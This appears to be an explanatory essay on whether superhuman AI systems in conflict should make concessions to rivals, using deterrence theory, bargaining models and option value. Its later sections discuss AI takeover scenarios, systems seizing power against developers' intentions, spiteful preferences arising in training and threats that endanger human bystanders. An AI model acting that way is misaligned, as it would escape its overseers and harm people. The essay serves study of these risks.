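# Irreversible conflict between superhuman AI systems as a reason for accommodation

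## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

As companies, armies and governments hand more of their work to AI, very capable systems with different goals may deal with one another directly, and some of those dealings may turn hostile. Great powers have fought each other many times, and the losers often recovered. Some writers on AI risk think that a war between superhuman AI systems, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at strategy, science and engineering, could make recovery impossible. They conclude that such a system should make concessions to a rival even at the risk of looking weak. The argument is about future systems and does not depend on whether any current system is superhuman.

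In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. Conflict between superhuman AI systems could cause an irreversible loss, one that no later action can make good.
2. Firmness, which means refusing concessions and keeping credible threats in place, carries some risk of such a conflict.
3. Accommodation carries less risk.
4. What accommodation costs is smaller than that loss, or the system can recover it later.
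5. So a superhuman AI system facing a rival should accommodate.

Each step faces its own test.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1 | How could such a conflict destroy value permanently? Could its outcome be locked in? How lasting were the effects of past great-power wars? |
| 2 | Would rival AI systems behave like great powers? What did the debate over nuclear war conclude about irreversible risks? |
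| 3 | Does accommodation prevent conflict or invite coercion? How do current AI models behave in simulated crises? |
| 4 | Could a settlement be locked in, as well as the outcome of a war? |
| 5 | When does an irreversible loss favour accommodation? |

Step 5 needs a separate test because it does not follow logically from the other four. A very small drop in risk might not justify a very large concession.

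### Accommodation, deterrence and costly conflict

Accommodation means meeting some of a rival's demands, or forgoing threats and advantages, to lower the risk of conflict. A party can accommodate a rival that has demanded nothing. For example, the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that around 1960 some American defence analysts thought both superpowers would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. A less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less to fear from cooperating. But the United States would lose some of its power to coerce, and the Soviet Union might rely on its new safety to commit hostile acts elsewhere.

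Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, a threat's effect depends on how much harm the rival expects and how likely it thinks that harm is, so a threat can fail when the two sides disagree about either. A system fully resolved to retaliate may therefore fail to deter a rival that thinks the threat is a bluff. Firmness relies on deterrence on every issue. Accommodation usually gives up only part of it, because a system can yield on one issue and keep its threats in place on the rest.

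Costly conflict is conflict whose result every party likes less than some outcome they could have agreed on. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) illustrates this with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. The first can expect *pd* − *c* from war, and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let it award the territory at the same odds, and each avoids losing *c*.

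For example, if the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the cost of war to each country is 15, then war is worth 45 to the first country and 25 to the second. If the territory can be divided, any split that gives the first country between 45 and 75 is better for both than war. Accommodation by the first country means settling towards the lower end of that range, or even below it.

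If the cost of war rises to 80, the expected results fall to −20 and −40, and either country would do better to hand over the whole territory than to fight for it. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis was roughly like this, since a global nuclear war would have been so bad that both governments would probably have preferred complete surrender.

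The same arithmetic gives each side a reason to demand that surrender. Jervis points out that when mutual defiance is the worst outcome for both sides, the situation becomes the game of Chicken, in which each player tries to convince the other that it will not swerve. In Clifton's version, a player who swerves alone loses 1, the player who drives on gains 1, and both lose 10 if they crash. Because yielding loses much less than crashing, a rival who knows this can exploit it. A larger loss in step 1 therefore strengthens the case for giving way, but it also gives more leverage to whichever side seems readier to risk a crash.

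### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Step 3 depends on why wars start, and the study of international politics offers two opposed accounts.

One of them builds on the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Jervis illustrates it with the naval rivalry before the First World War. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, held that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain closer to Berlin. He was only half right, because the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, as the Germans knew.

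In the spiral model, states that want security end up at war because they misread each other's defensive moves as hostile and respond in kind. In the deterrence model, war starts when an aggressor mistakes a defender's concessions for weakness. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, but cautions that each model only approximates the war that inspired it. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* notes that both sides make a mistake in the deterrence model. The defender wrongly expects a concession to satisfy the aggressor, and the aggressor then wrongly expects the defender never to carry out its threats.

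British policy towards Germany in the 1930s shows how the same concession can have opposite effects on different rivals. Partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the previous war, British leaders thought Hitler wanted only to put right some limited and legitimate grievances. A security-seeking rival, which wants to keep what it has and arms out of fear, would have taken British concessions as some evidence that Britain meant it no harm, and so as a reason to relax. Hitler was an expansionist rival, one that takes more whenever it expects to succeed. Such a rival learns from a concession that the other side would rather not fight, and as late as the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Jervis judges that the policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, and that it helped destroy Europe. He does not think firmness would have kept the peace,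 but writes that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier and on better terms.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two models is therefore about what the particular rival is like. Step 3 is plausible against a frightened rival but doubtful against one that is merely waiting, and the two can look alike from outside. The difference is so hard to establish that the United States resorted to asking Stalin directly shortly after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler. Even access to the rival's private deliberations would not settle the matter, because a rival that knew of the access could stage them. Jervis advises choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival is wrong, which means combining threats with reassurance. He concedes that neither statesmen nor scholars have fully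 worked out how to do this.

Rising hostility does not show which model applies either. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis argues that the exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, even though it looks like a spiral. Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred war to accepting that dominance, so a small gesture of goodwill would not have resolved the conflict.

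Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, makes two points that matter for AI systems. He objects that the two models leave out rivals that are both greedy and insecure. Conceding to such a rival may ease its fear but also feed its ambition. He also warns against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory in general. The model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist and knows the defender is harmless, and that backing down on one issue damages the defender's credibility on others. Someone can reject all of these assumptions and still think that threats often deter.

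The other refinement concerns the causes of spirals. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera treats as a separate category those caused by the security dilemma itself, in which a state knowingly endangers others by taking steps to protect itself. Superhuman systems might understand each other far better than governments do, which would help with spirals caused by misunderstanding. It would help much less when each side sees the other's position accurately but still cannot protect itself without threatening the other.

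### How large a loss is, and whether anyone can undo it

The size of a loss is separate from its permanence. A war that destroys a country's factories and ports causes an enormous loss, but the survivors can rebuild them. If a fire burns the only copy of a minor poem, the loss is small but permanent. Step 1 has force because the loss it describes is both large and permanent.

Most real losses are only partly recoverable. A rebuilt country may regain its old output within a generation, but it cannot bring back its dead, so anyone who calls a loss recoverable has to specify which part. Torges mentions larger stakes, including that conflict could consume a share of the resources in space that a civilisation might one day use. A loss can also become permanent through lock-in, after which an important feature of the long-run future has only a few likely outcomes left.

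The distinction also applies to step 4, because concessions can be permanent too. According to Jervis, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent after the Napoleonic Wars because it was hard to reach and could still stop an aggressor that had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger by that point, so it could not safely risk a mistaken concession as Britain could. Americans later had the same argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country would still have a margin of safety if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly result in catastrophe.

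What a party gives away matters too. Some resources are cumulative, in MIT OpenCourseWare's term, meaning that they add to the rival's strength and let it take what it could not take before. For an AI system, these would presumably include computing power, energy and weapons. A system that handed them over expecting to recover them later might be unable to.

### Who is in conflict with whom

"Conflict involving AI" can mean three things. AI systems may fight for goals of their own. They may fight on behalf of human principals, the people or organisations they act for. Or states may fight each other using AI for weapons and advice, while people still make the decisions. The argument for accommodation concerns the first two, in which AI systems make the decisions. The third, like the crises of 1914 and 1962, provides evidence by analogy.

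Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Torges again uses the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The American and Soviet governments came to the brink of total nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe.

If AI systems act for themselves, a war that looks ruinous to humans might suit the systems fighting it, for instance if one of them valued its rival's suffering for its own sake. Such a war would not be a costly conflict under the definition above, because no settlement would please every party more, and an offer to accommodate would have little chance of success.

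### Where the concern was set out

The worry took its present form in research on cooperation between AI systems, much of it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which aims to reduce the risk that advanced AI leads to suffering on a cosmic scale. Clifton's research agenda for the centre, published in January 2020, is about "cooperation failures", which include destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Clifton suggests that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties. He adds that people assisted by narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published by Allan Dafoe and colleagues in December 2020, drew attention to the wider field. It covers every situation where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, from driving on a highway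 to keeping the peace.

Torges turned the concern into a claim about existential risk, arguing that bargaining between AI systems could fail badly enough to cause human extinction or worse, even if the systems are aligned and have superhuman bargaining skill. Two capable systems may disagree about what division is fair, and one may have committed to refusing unfair offers so that others cannot exploit it. He proposes that developers coordinate in advance by building compatible systems or a single joint one. This is quite different from telling a system to give ground, so a reader can accept his diagnosis without accepting step 5.

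Hammond and colleagues have since classed conflict as one of three kinds of failure among agents. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but still fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different but partly overlapping goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as when pricing programs keep prices high. They also list seven factors that can contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

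Conflict in this taxonomy means any outcome short of the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so it includes an overfished lake as well as a war. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as systems become more capable, but think conflict may get worse because the agents' own objectives are at odds with the result people want. They also think AI might help by searching for settlements that human negotiators miss and monitoring whether the parties keep to them.

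None of this shows how much a conflict between superhuman systems would destroy. In a 2022 sequence of posts, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk assume that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high enough to deserve attention, and say that they will not argue for this.

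## When does an irreversible loss favour accommodation?

Even if the loss would be as large as these researchers assume, a system that wants to avoid it needs to know which policy makes war less likely and what it would give up by choosing that policy. A small model combines these two factors.

### A model of the choice

A system faces a rival that is expansionist with probability *p* and otherwise security-seeking. The system can choose firmness or accommodation. It loses *W* if there is a war and *E* if it is exploited, meaning that an expansionist rival keeps what the system concedes and uses it against the system.

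Firmness leads to war with a security-seeking rival with probability *s*, because the rival may mistake the system's threats for preparations to attack. It leads to war with an expansionist rival with probability *d*, because that rival may not believe the threats. Accommodation leads to war with an expansionist rival with probability *a*, because concessions may tempt it to keep making demands until the system refuses one. To keep the algebra short, we assume that a security-seeking rival answers accommodation with peace and that the system loses nothing by conceding to it.

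The expected cost of firmness is *W*[(1 − *p*)*s* + *pd*]. The expected cost of accommodation is *pE* + *paW*. Accommodation is therefore better when

*W*[(1 − *p*)*s* − *p*(*a* − *d*)] > *pE*

The bracketed term is the amount by which accommodation lowers the overall chance of war. (1 − *p*)*s* is the chance of a war caused by fear, which accommodation prevents, and *p*(*a* − *d*) is the extra chance of war with an expansionist rival, which accommodation adds. The right-hand side is the expected loss from conceding to an expansionist rival.

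Nobody has measured these quantities for AI systems, so the numbers here only illustrate how the parts of the model interact. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is expansionist, and that firmness leads to war 5 per cent of the time with a security-seeking rival and 2 per cent of the time with an expansionist one. The overall chance of war under firmness is then 4.1 per cent.

| Assumption about the expansionist rival | Chance of war under accommodation | Better policy |
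|---|---|---|
| Concessions do not make it more warlike (*a* = 0.02) | 0.6% | Accommodation, once *W* exceeds about 8.6 times *E* |
| Concessions make it much more warlike (*a* = 0.15) | 4.5% | Firmness, however large *W* is |
| Concessions do not make it more warlike, but exploitation costs as much as war (*a* = 0.02, *E* = *W*) | 0.6% | Firmness |

When concessions do not weaken deterrence, accommodation lowers the risk of war by 3.5 percentage points, which justifies the concessions if the war would be bad enough. But if concessions raise the chance of war with an expansionist rival above about 13.7 per cent, accommodation makes war more likely overall, and the worse that war would be, the stronger the case for firmness. Higher stakes favour whichever policy makes war less likely, but do not determine which policy that is. Historical evidence on whether concessions invite attack therefore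 matters more than any estimate of how bad the war would be.

Accommodation is also the worse choice if exploitation does as much harm as war. It still makes war much rarer, but it replaces a 4.1 per cent chance of disaster with a 30 per cent chance of an equally bad one. With these numbers, accommodation is worthwhile only if exploitation does less than about 12 per cent as much harm as war. If a rival could make its gains permanent, few people would be confident that the harm was that small.

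The answer is also sensitive to *p*. If *a* stays at 0.15 and the chance of an expansionist rival is 20 per cent, accommodation is better when the loss from war is more than about 14 times the loss from exploitation. At 25 per cent the threshold rises to 50 times, and at 30 per cent accommodation is not better however large the loss from war. Nobody can tell a 25 per cent chance of an expansionist rival from a 30 per cent chance, and governments have struggled to make much cruder judgements about their rivals.

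Glaser added rivals that are both greedy and insecure to the older models, and the calculation needs to count them separately. Suppose one rival in ten is of this type and would otherwise have counted as security-seeking. Suppose also that firmness towards such a rival leads to war 7 per cent of the time, because it is both frightened and hard to deter, and that accommodation does so 5 per cent of the time. If concessions do not make purely expansionist rivals more warlike, war now has to be 12.5 times as bad as exploitation before accommodation is better, up from 8.6 times.

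### Why the probabilities move

The model treats the chances of war as fixed, but in an actual rivalry they depend on the stakes and on what each side believes about the other. Game theorists have worked out several ways this happens.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, study two players who choose at the same moment between a dovish and a hawkish action. Each gets 1 if both are dovish and 0 if both are hawkish. A player who is hawkish against a dove gets *g*, which is less than 1, and a dove who meets a hawk loses *l*. Some players are "bad" and always choose the hawkish action. Two normal players can keep the peace only if each thinks the chance that the other is bad is no higher than

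1 / (1 + *l*/(1 − *g*))

If *g* is 0 and the dove's loss is 1, peace is possible with up to a 50 per cent chance of a bad opponent. The limit falls to 10 per cent if the loss is 9, and to 1 per cent if the loss is 99. Two systems that both want peace may therefore fail to get it when a single misplaced concession would ruin them.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky measure these losses against the gap between peace and mutual conflict. A worse war widens that gap and makes peace easier to keep, as long as the harm from exploitation does not grow with it. This agrees with the decision model, in which the ratio of *W* to *E* matters, not *W* alone.

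Jervis reached a similar conclusion without algebra. He argued that fear of exploitation is the main driver of the security dilemma, and that the best situation is one where a state loses little if others cheat but a great deal if cooperation breaks down. States can often risk some trust because they are hard to destroy. He quoted Adam Smith, who told a friend worried that war would ruin England that there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". An AI system that ran in a single data centre would be much easier to destroy than one with copies on several continents.

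Better reasoning would not remove the risk that firmness frightens a peaceful rival. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, shows that an arms build-up can give even unbiased observers rational grounds to be more afraid. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, in which one side moves first, illustrates how quickly this can happen. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is bad and knows that it misreads one peaceful move in ten as hostile. After it sees one apparently hostile move, Bayes' rule puts that chance at 53 per cent, although the defender has reasoned correctly and the rival may have done nothing wrong.

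Conflict can be likely even when the chance of facing an aggressor is low. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), two governments decide simultaneously whether to buy new weapons. Nearly all types of government would most like neither side to arm, but a tiny fraction arm whatever the other does. Some governments are nervous enough to arm in case they face one of these aggressors, and others arm because the nervous ones will. If governments differ enough in how strongly they lean towards arming, this fear spreads through all the remaining types and an arms race is certain, however rare the aggressors are.

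Baliga and Sjöström also find a remedy that involves no concession. Before they decide whether to arm, the two governments exchange messages that bind neither side and carry no penalty. If real aggressors are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. The messages are informative because not every government claims to be peaceful. A fairly tough government mainly wants to match its opponent, so it announces that it is a hawk to get a clear answer. Peaceful governments and extremely tough ones both call themselves doves, because they mainly want the other side not to arm. The remedy fails where striking first brings a large advantage, because a government that would attack a peaceful neighbour has to be deterred rather than reassured.

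*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2017) complicates the idea that a more damaging war is a safer one. In its model, two players each hold part of a territory, and either can claim the rest and commit itself to fight unless the other gives way. Suppose each holds half, the whole is worth 100, a challenger wins 60 per cent of fights, and both players care only about average results. If fighting does 10 worth of damage to each side, a defender can expect 30 from resisting, so a challenger can safely demand 70 of the 100. If the damage to each side is 20, the challenger can demand 80, and if it is 40, the challenger can demand everything.

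Challenges thus become more tempting as the cost of war rises, and war breaks out when both sides challenge at once. Once the cost passes 40, a challenger has nothing more to demand. Any further increase only makes war worse, so challenges become rarer and war less likely. If a war between superhuman systems cost far more than anything they were fighting over, it would be in this second range. Wars would be rare, but a defender would give up everything to whoever moved first, so *W* would have driven *E* to its maximum.

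Baliga and Sjöström conclude from this that a player can leave its rival with less to gain from a challenge by reducing what it would itself lose in a conflict, because it will then concede less. An AI system might do this with backups and dispersed hardware, and so lower the risk of war without making concessions. Jervis adds that the protection must be passive. A state that becomes safe by growing stronger than everyone else can use its safety to exploit them, and they will arm in response.

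### What permanence adds to size

The decision model represents a permanent loss and an enormous but recoverable one in the same way, as a large number. But a permanent loss also removes later choices, and economists have a way to value those. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year showed that it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. The value of keeping it open is called option value, or often quasi-option value in environmental economics. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

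Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with a tract of wild land and two periods. In the first period the owner can build on the land or leave it alone. By the start of the second, the owner has learned what the land would be worth either way. An owner who has built is stuck with the result. An owner who has waited can choose whichever use has turned out better. If *X* is the later value of the built land and *Y* the later value of the wild land, the option value is

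E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*])

where E[ ] means the average over everything that might happen. Choosing after learning can never be worse on average than choosing beforehand, so this quantity is never negative. It does not depend on any dislike of risk.

A system considering an attack on a rival before the rival grows stronger has a similar choice. Holding back is a form of accommodation, because it forgoes an advantage. Suppose the system would lose 20 by attacking now, and the attack could not be undone. If the system waits, it learns whether the rival is hostile. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is, and the system would then have to fight on worse terms and lose 40. Otherwise it loses nothing by waiting. The average loss from waiting is 12, which is less than the 20 from attacking, so the system should wait.

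Now suppose that by the time the system learns the rival is hostile, the rival has already won permanently, a loss of 100. The average loss from waiting is then 30, so attacking is better, with a loss of 20. The system learns as much as before but can no longer act on it. Waiting therefore loses 18 more on average than before, and that difference is the value of still being able to fight after learning that the rival is hostile.

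Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility does not always make waiting the better choice. A decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will undervalue waiting, but may still find that the irreversible step is right after correcting that error. Supporters of accommodation sometimes overlook this possibility.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows that irreversibility can be a reason both to delay a policy and to adopt it now. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait until the damage from pollution is better understood. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and damage to ecosystems can be permanent, which is a reason to act now. The right timing depends on which of these matters more and how uncertain each is. Accommodation between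 rival AI systems involves a similar conflict, because an irreversible war is a reason to hold back and irreversible domination is a reason not to, so both need to be considered.

### Learning about the rival before it is too late

Waiting has option value only if the system learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not anybody builds from information that only building can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field contains oil worth extracting. The case for taking some action is stronger when only action can produce the information.

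Rivals are often like the oil field, in that waiting may reveal little about them. A system that has been quiet for years could still be waiting for a better time to act, so the other system may have to offer it something and see how it responds.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) explains when an offer of this kind can work. Trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) illustrates Kydd's model with simple payoffs. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile player, these payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if both defect and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects. The game has two rounds, and the stakes in the first can be smaller or larger than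 in the second.

Suppose each player has a one in three chance of being benign. With these payoffs, if the first round is worth less than two thirds of the second, a hostile player may gain by cooperating at first and defecting when more is at stake. If the first round is worth more than twice the second, even a benign player will not risk cooperating. Between those limits, benign players can cooperate while hostile ones defect, so each player learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

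Kydd shows that some such range exists however little the players trust each other, but it can be very narrow. With the same payoffs and a one in ten chance that the opponent is benign, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second. A system would have to judge the value of its opening offer quite precisely and also know how its rival valued that offer.

Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for about a dollar a round. Benign pairs cooperated most often after a first round with intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much, so cooperation at higher stakes was better evidence of good intentions. But cooperation fell well short of the prediction.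 When the chance of a benign opponent was one in three, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Superhuman systems might come closer to the theory than students do, but the students had the advantage of knowing the game's rules and payoffs exactly.

These results favour a gradual kind of accommodation that the one-shot model leaves out. A system can make a small concession, watch the response, and use what it learns to revise *p* before it risks anything larger. Jervis likewise thinks that wars between satisfied states would be much more common if international politics did not consist mostly of small transactions, in which one betrayal does little harm. The method requires a first concession that the system could lose without serious harm. No such concession is available if a rival could win with a single move, or if the first thing it wants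 would make it unbeatable.

### Risk that accumulates

A rivalry may last much longer than two rounds, and a low annual risk then adds up. If there is a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one war. People could still have a future after a war they could recover from, but if recovery were impossible, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that they had no future beyond that century.

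By the same calculation, a safer policy that cuts a constant risk of war from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent raises the average time until war from 100 years to 1,000. Pindyck discusses a model by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher in which a catastrophe could arrive at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero. He notes that this risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate, and he calls the effect very limited. He is right for a regulator weighing costs over the next few decades, but for someone who thinks that most of what matters lies thousands of years ahead, a discount rate of even 1 per cent removes nearly all of it.

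Accumulated risk is a reason to accept some loss or danger now in return for a lower risk later, whether through accommodation or preventive war. Suppose a showdown carries a 20 per cent chance of ruin but would otherwise end the rivalry. If the rivalry carries a 1 per cent annual risk of ruin, its cumulative risk passes 20 per cent after about 22 years, so anyone who expects it to last longer than that has an argument for the showdown.

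Both calculations assume a constant annual risk of war. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the chance that war ever occurs is only about 18 per cent, and the showdown loses most of its appeal. A concession that secures ten years of peace is therefore worth much more if the parties use that time to develop monitoring, communication and safer weapons than if they resume the same dispute afterwards.

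The risk of war is harder to reduce when the war would be irreversible. People have made aviation and surgery safer largely by studying failures, but nobody would be left to study such a war. Years of peace are also weak evidence that the risk is low. A policy with a 1 per cent annual risk of war has a 74 per cent chance of producing thirty years without one, and a policy with a 0.1 per cent annual risk has a 97 per cent chance. An observer who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely would, after thirty peaceful years, put the chance of the lower one at only 57 per cent. Near misses and smaller wars are more informative, provided that somebody survives to record them honestly.

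In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, learning depends on having another chance. If both players can see when one has misread the other, two normal players eventually learn that they are both normal and remain at peace, because each gets as many attempts as it needs. If misreadings are private, each may blame the other for starting the trouble, and they can become trapped in a conflict that neither ever tries to end, even when misreadings are very rare. Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that such tragic conflicts between security seekers should be a small share of all conflicts, but that result may not hold when the game is repeated. If any round could be the last, even players who see every mistake may run out of attempts before they learn to trust each other.

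### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In the most ambitious version of the argument, a war between superhuman systems could destroy so much that nothing else counts, so a system should do whatever makes such a war less likely. In the decision model, this means letting *W* grow without limit while *E* stays fixed. The size of *E* then stops mattering, and reducing the chance of war by one in a billion justifies any finite concession.

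But the decision then depends entirely on the sign of the bracket, which is a difference between rough guesses. With the numbers used earlier, the bracket is slightly positive if concessions lead to war with an expansionist rival 13 per cent of the time and slightly negative if they do so 15 per cent of the time. A huge *W* magnifies errors in the estimate as much as the estimate itself, so a person who treats *W* as unlimited would have to regard accommodation as overwhelmingly right at 13 per cent and overwhelmingly wrong at 15 per cent.

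If permanent war counts as an unlimited loss because it wipes out the long-run future, then by the same reasoning permanent domination by a hostile rival may count as one too. The system must then compare the chances of the two disasters, much as Gregory Kavka proposed for nuclear deterrence. In the worked example that comparison favoured firmness, the opposite of what the argument was meant to establish.

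A third objection concerns manipulation. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the victim doubts him, he raises the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth outweighs the money. Threats work the same way. A system that decides only by multiplying stakes by probabilities should give up something worth 1 to avoid a one in a million chance of losing more than a million. A rival that knows this can win concessions by naming a larger loss, without becoming more dangerous or more believable.

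The system can reply that larger threats are less believable. This protects it only if its confidence in a threat falls faster than the threatened loss rises, and honest estimates may not do so. It can also judge its response as a standing policy. Giving in once may look like a small loss, but a known willingness to give in brings more threats, and the system should count the combined losses from them. This is a good reason to resist threats made to extract something. It is less help against a danger that nobody is using as leverage, such as an accidental war between two systems that each expect the other to attack.

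Ignoring any probability below some threshold is a dangerous alternative, because small risks accumulate. A system that ignores every annual risk under 2 per cent will ignore a 1 per cent chance of war each year for a century, and so accept a 63 per cent chance of war over the century. It could apply the threshold to the whole century instead, but then its decision would depend on how it chose to divide up time.

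Another option is to cap how bad any outcome can be. Those who favour simply multiplying probability by loss have an argument against this. Most people would rather lose 1 for certain than face a 99 per cent chance of losing 1,000. They would presumably also prefer that gamble to one with a slightly smaller chance of losing 1,000 times more. If each step cuts the probability by 1 per cent and multiplies the loss by 1,000, the probability after 2,000 steps is about one in 500 million. Anyone who accepts every step must prefer the certain loss of 1 to that remote gamble. To avoid this conclusion, they must either hold that at some step a 1 per cent lower probability makes up for a loss 1,000 times larger, or give up the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Each response has defenders but none is comfortable, so the puzzle gives no decisive reason to dismiss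 small chances of enormous losses.

The case for accommodation can often avoid the puzzle. A 4 per cent chance of war is not tiny, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. If supporters could show that accommodation would bring the risk below 1 per cent, with only tolerable and recoverable losses, ordinary prudence would be enough to justify it. The difficulty arises when they cannot show that accommodation reduces the risk by any estimable amount, and rely on the size of *W* instead.

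## How could conflict between superhuman AI systems destroy value permanently?

The size of *W* depends on whose losses it includes. A system deciding whether to risk a war weighs how the war would affect its own goals, but people may lose far more than the system does. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* therefore distinguishes conflict that is harmful by human standards from conflict that is harmful by the standards of the systems involved.

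Suppose two systems dispute a territory, and in a war each of them would lose 15 units of value and the people who live there would lose 500. Both systems would rather settle. But suppose one of them would gain 5 units from a threat that carries a 10 per cent chance of war. Its expected loss from war is only 1.5 units, so it has a reason to make the threat, even though the inhabitants' expected loss is 50.

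Some preferences reduce a system's losses from war even further. If a spiteful system counts each unit of harm to its rival as a gain of 0.8, a war in which each side loses 15 units leaves it with a net loss of only 3. Training could produce such a preference by accident. If developers keep whichever agents score best relative to the others, an agent can do well by giving up some of its own points to make a competitor lose more. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that a system would lose nothing at all by fighting, but milder spite would still leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war.

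If a war between AI systems would be disastrous for people but do little damage to the systems themselves, a system that is indifferent to people has little or no reason of its own to avoid it. The argument for accommodation then applies only to systems whose goals include human welfare, or to the people who design and instruct AI systems.

A conflict could also destroy the losing AI system completely, even though people might lose very little. In a speculative essay by the pseudonymous A. Nobody, one system erases another within seconds, and researchers see only a program that has stopped working for no obvious reason.

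### Humanity as a bystander

A war between machines could kill everyone because people need much narrower physical conditions than machines do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists some of them, including oxygen, liquid water, moderate temperatures and complex food. Machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Earth could become uninhabitable in many ways, though each one is unlikely. The argument compares an arbitrary, unstoppable system that transforms the whole planet to an arbitrary planet, which would probably be uninhabitable. The comparison is weaker for carefully designed systems, because people who want to survive would not build an arbitrary one.

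*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how people might die without anybody intending it. In its scenario, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland because they are more profitable, pollution that does not affect machines builds up, and most people starve. The scenario does not include a war, but a war would give AI systems a reason to expand their industry faster.

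Haste matters because a system that isn't rushed would give up very little by sparing people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay a dominant system's industrial expansion by less than a month. The system would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so it might accept the delay even if it cared about people only very slightly. If several systems are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down together, a system that pauses may lose part of its share to the others. If it lost 1 per cent, the loss would be at least ten million times larger than the loss from delay alone, and a slight concern for people would no longer be enough for it to spare them.

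In notes he calls low-effort and very speculative, one author at Redwood Research guesses that if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. These figures cover takeovers of every kind, and he gives no separate figure for war. A race between systems is one of three reasons he gives why a slight concern for people might fail to save them, and he puts the three together at around 20 per cent.

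Even a terrible war might not cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and survivors could have a worthwhile future without rebuilding today's institutions. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation argues in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy even for an AI.

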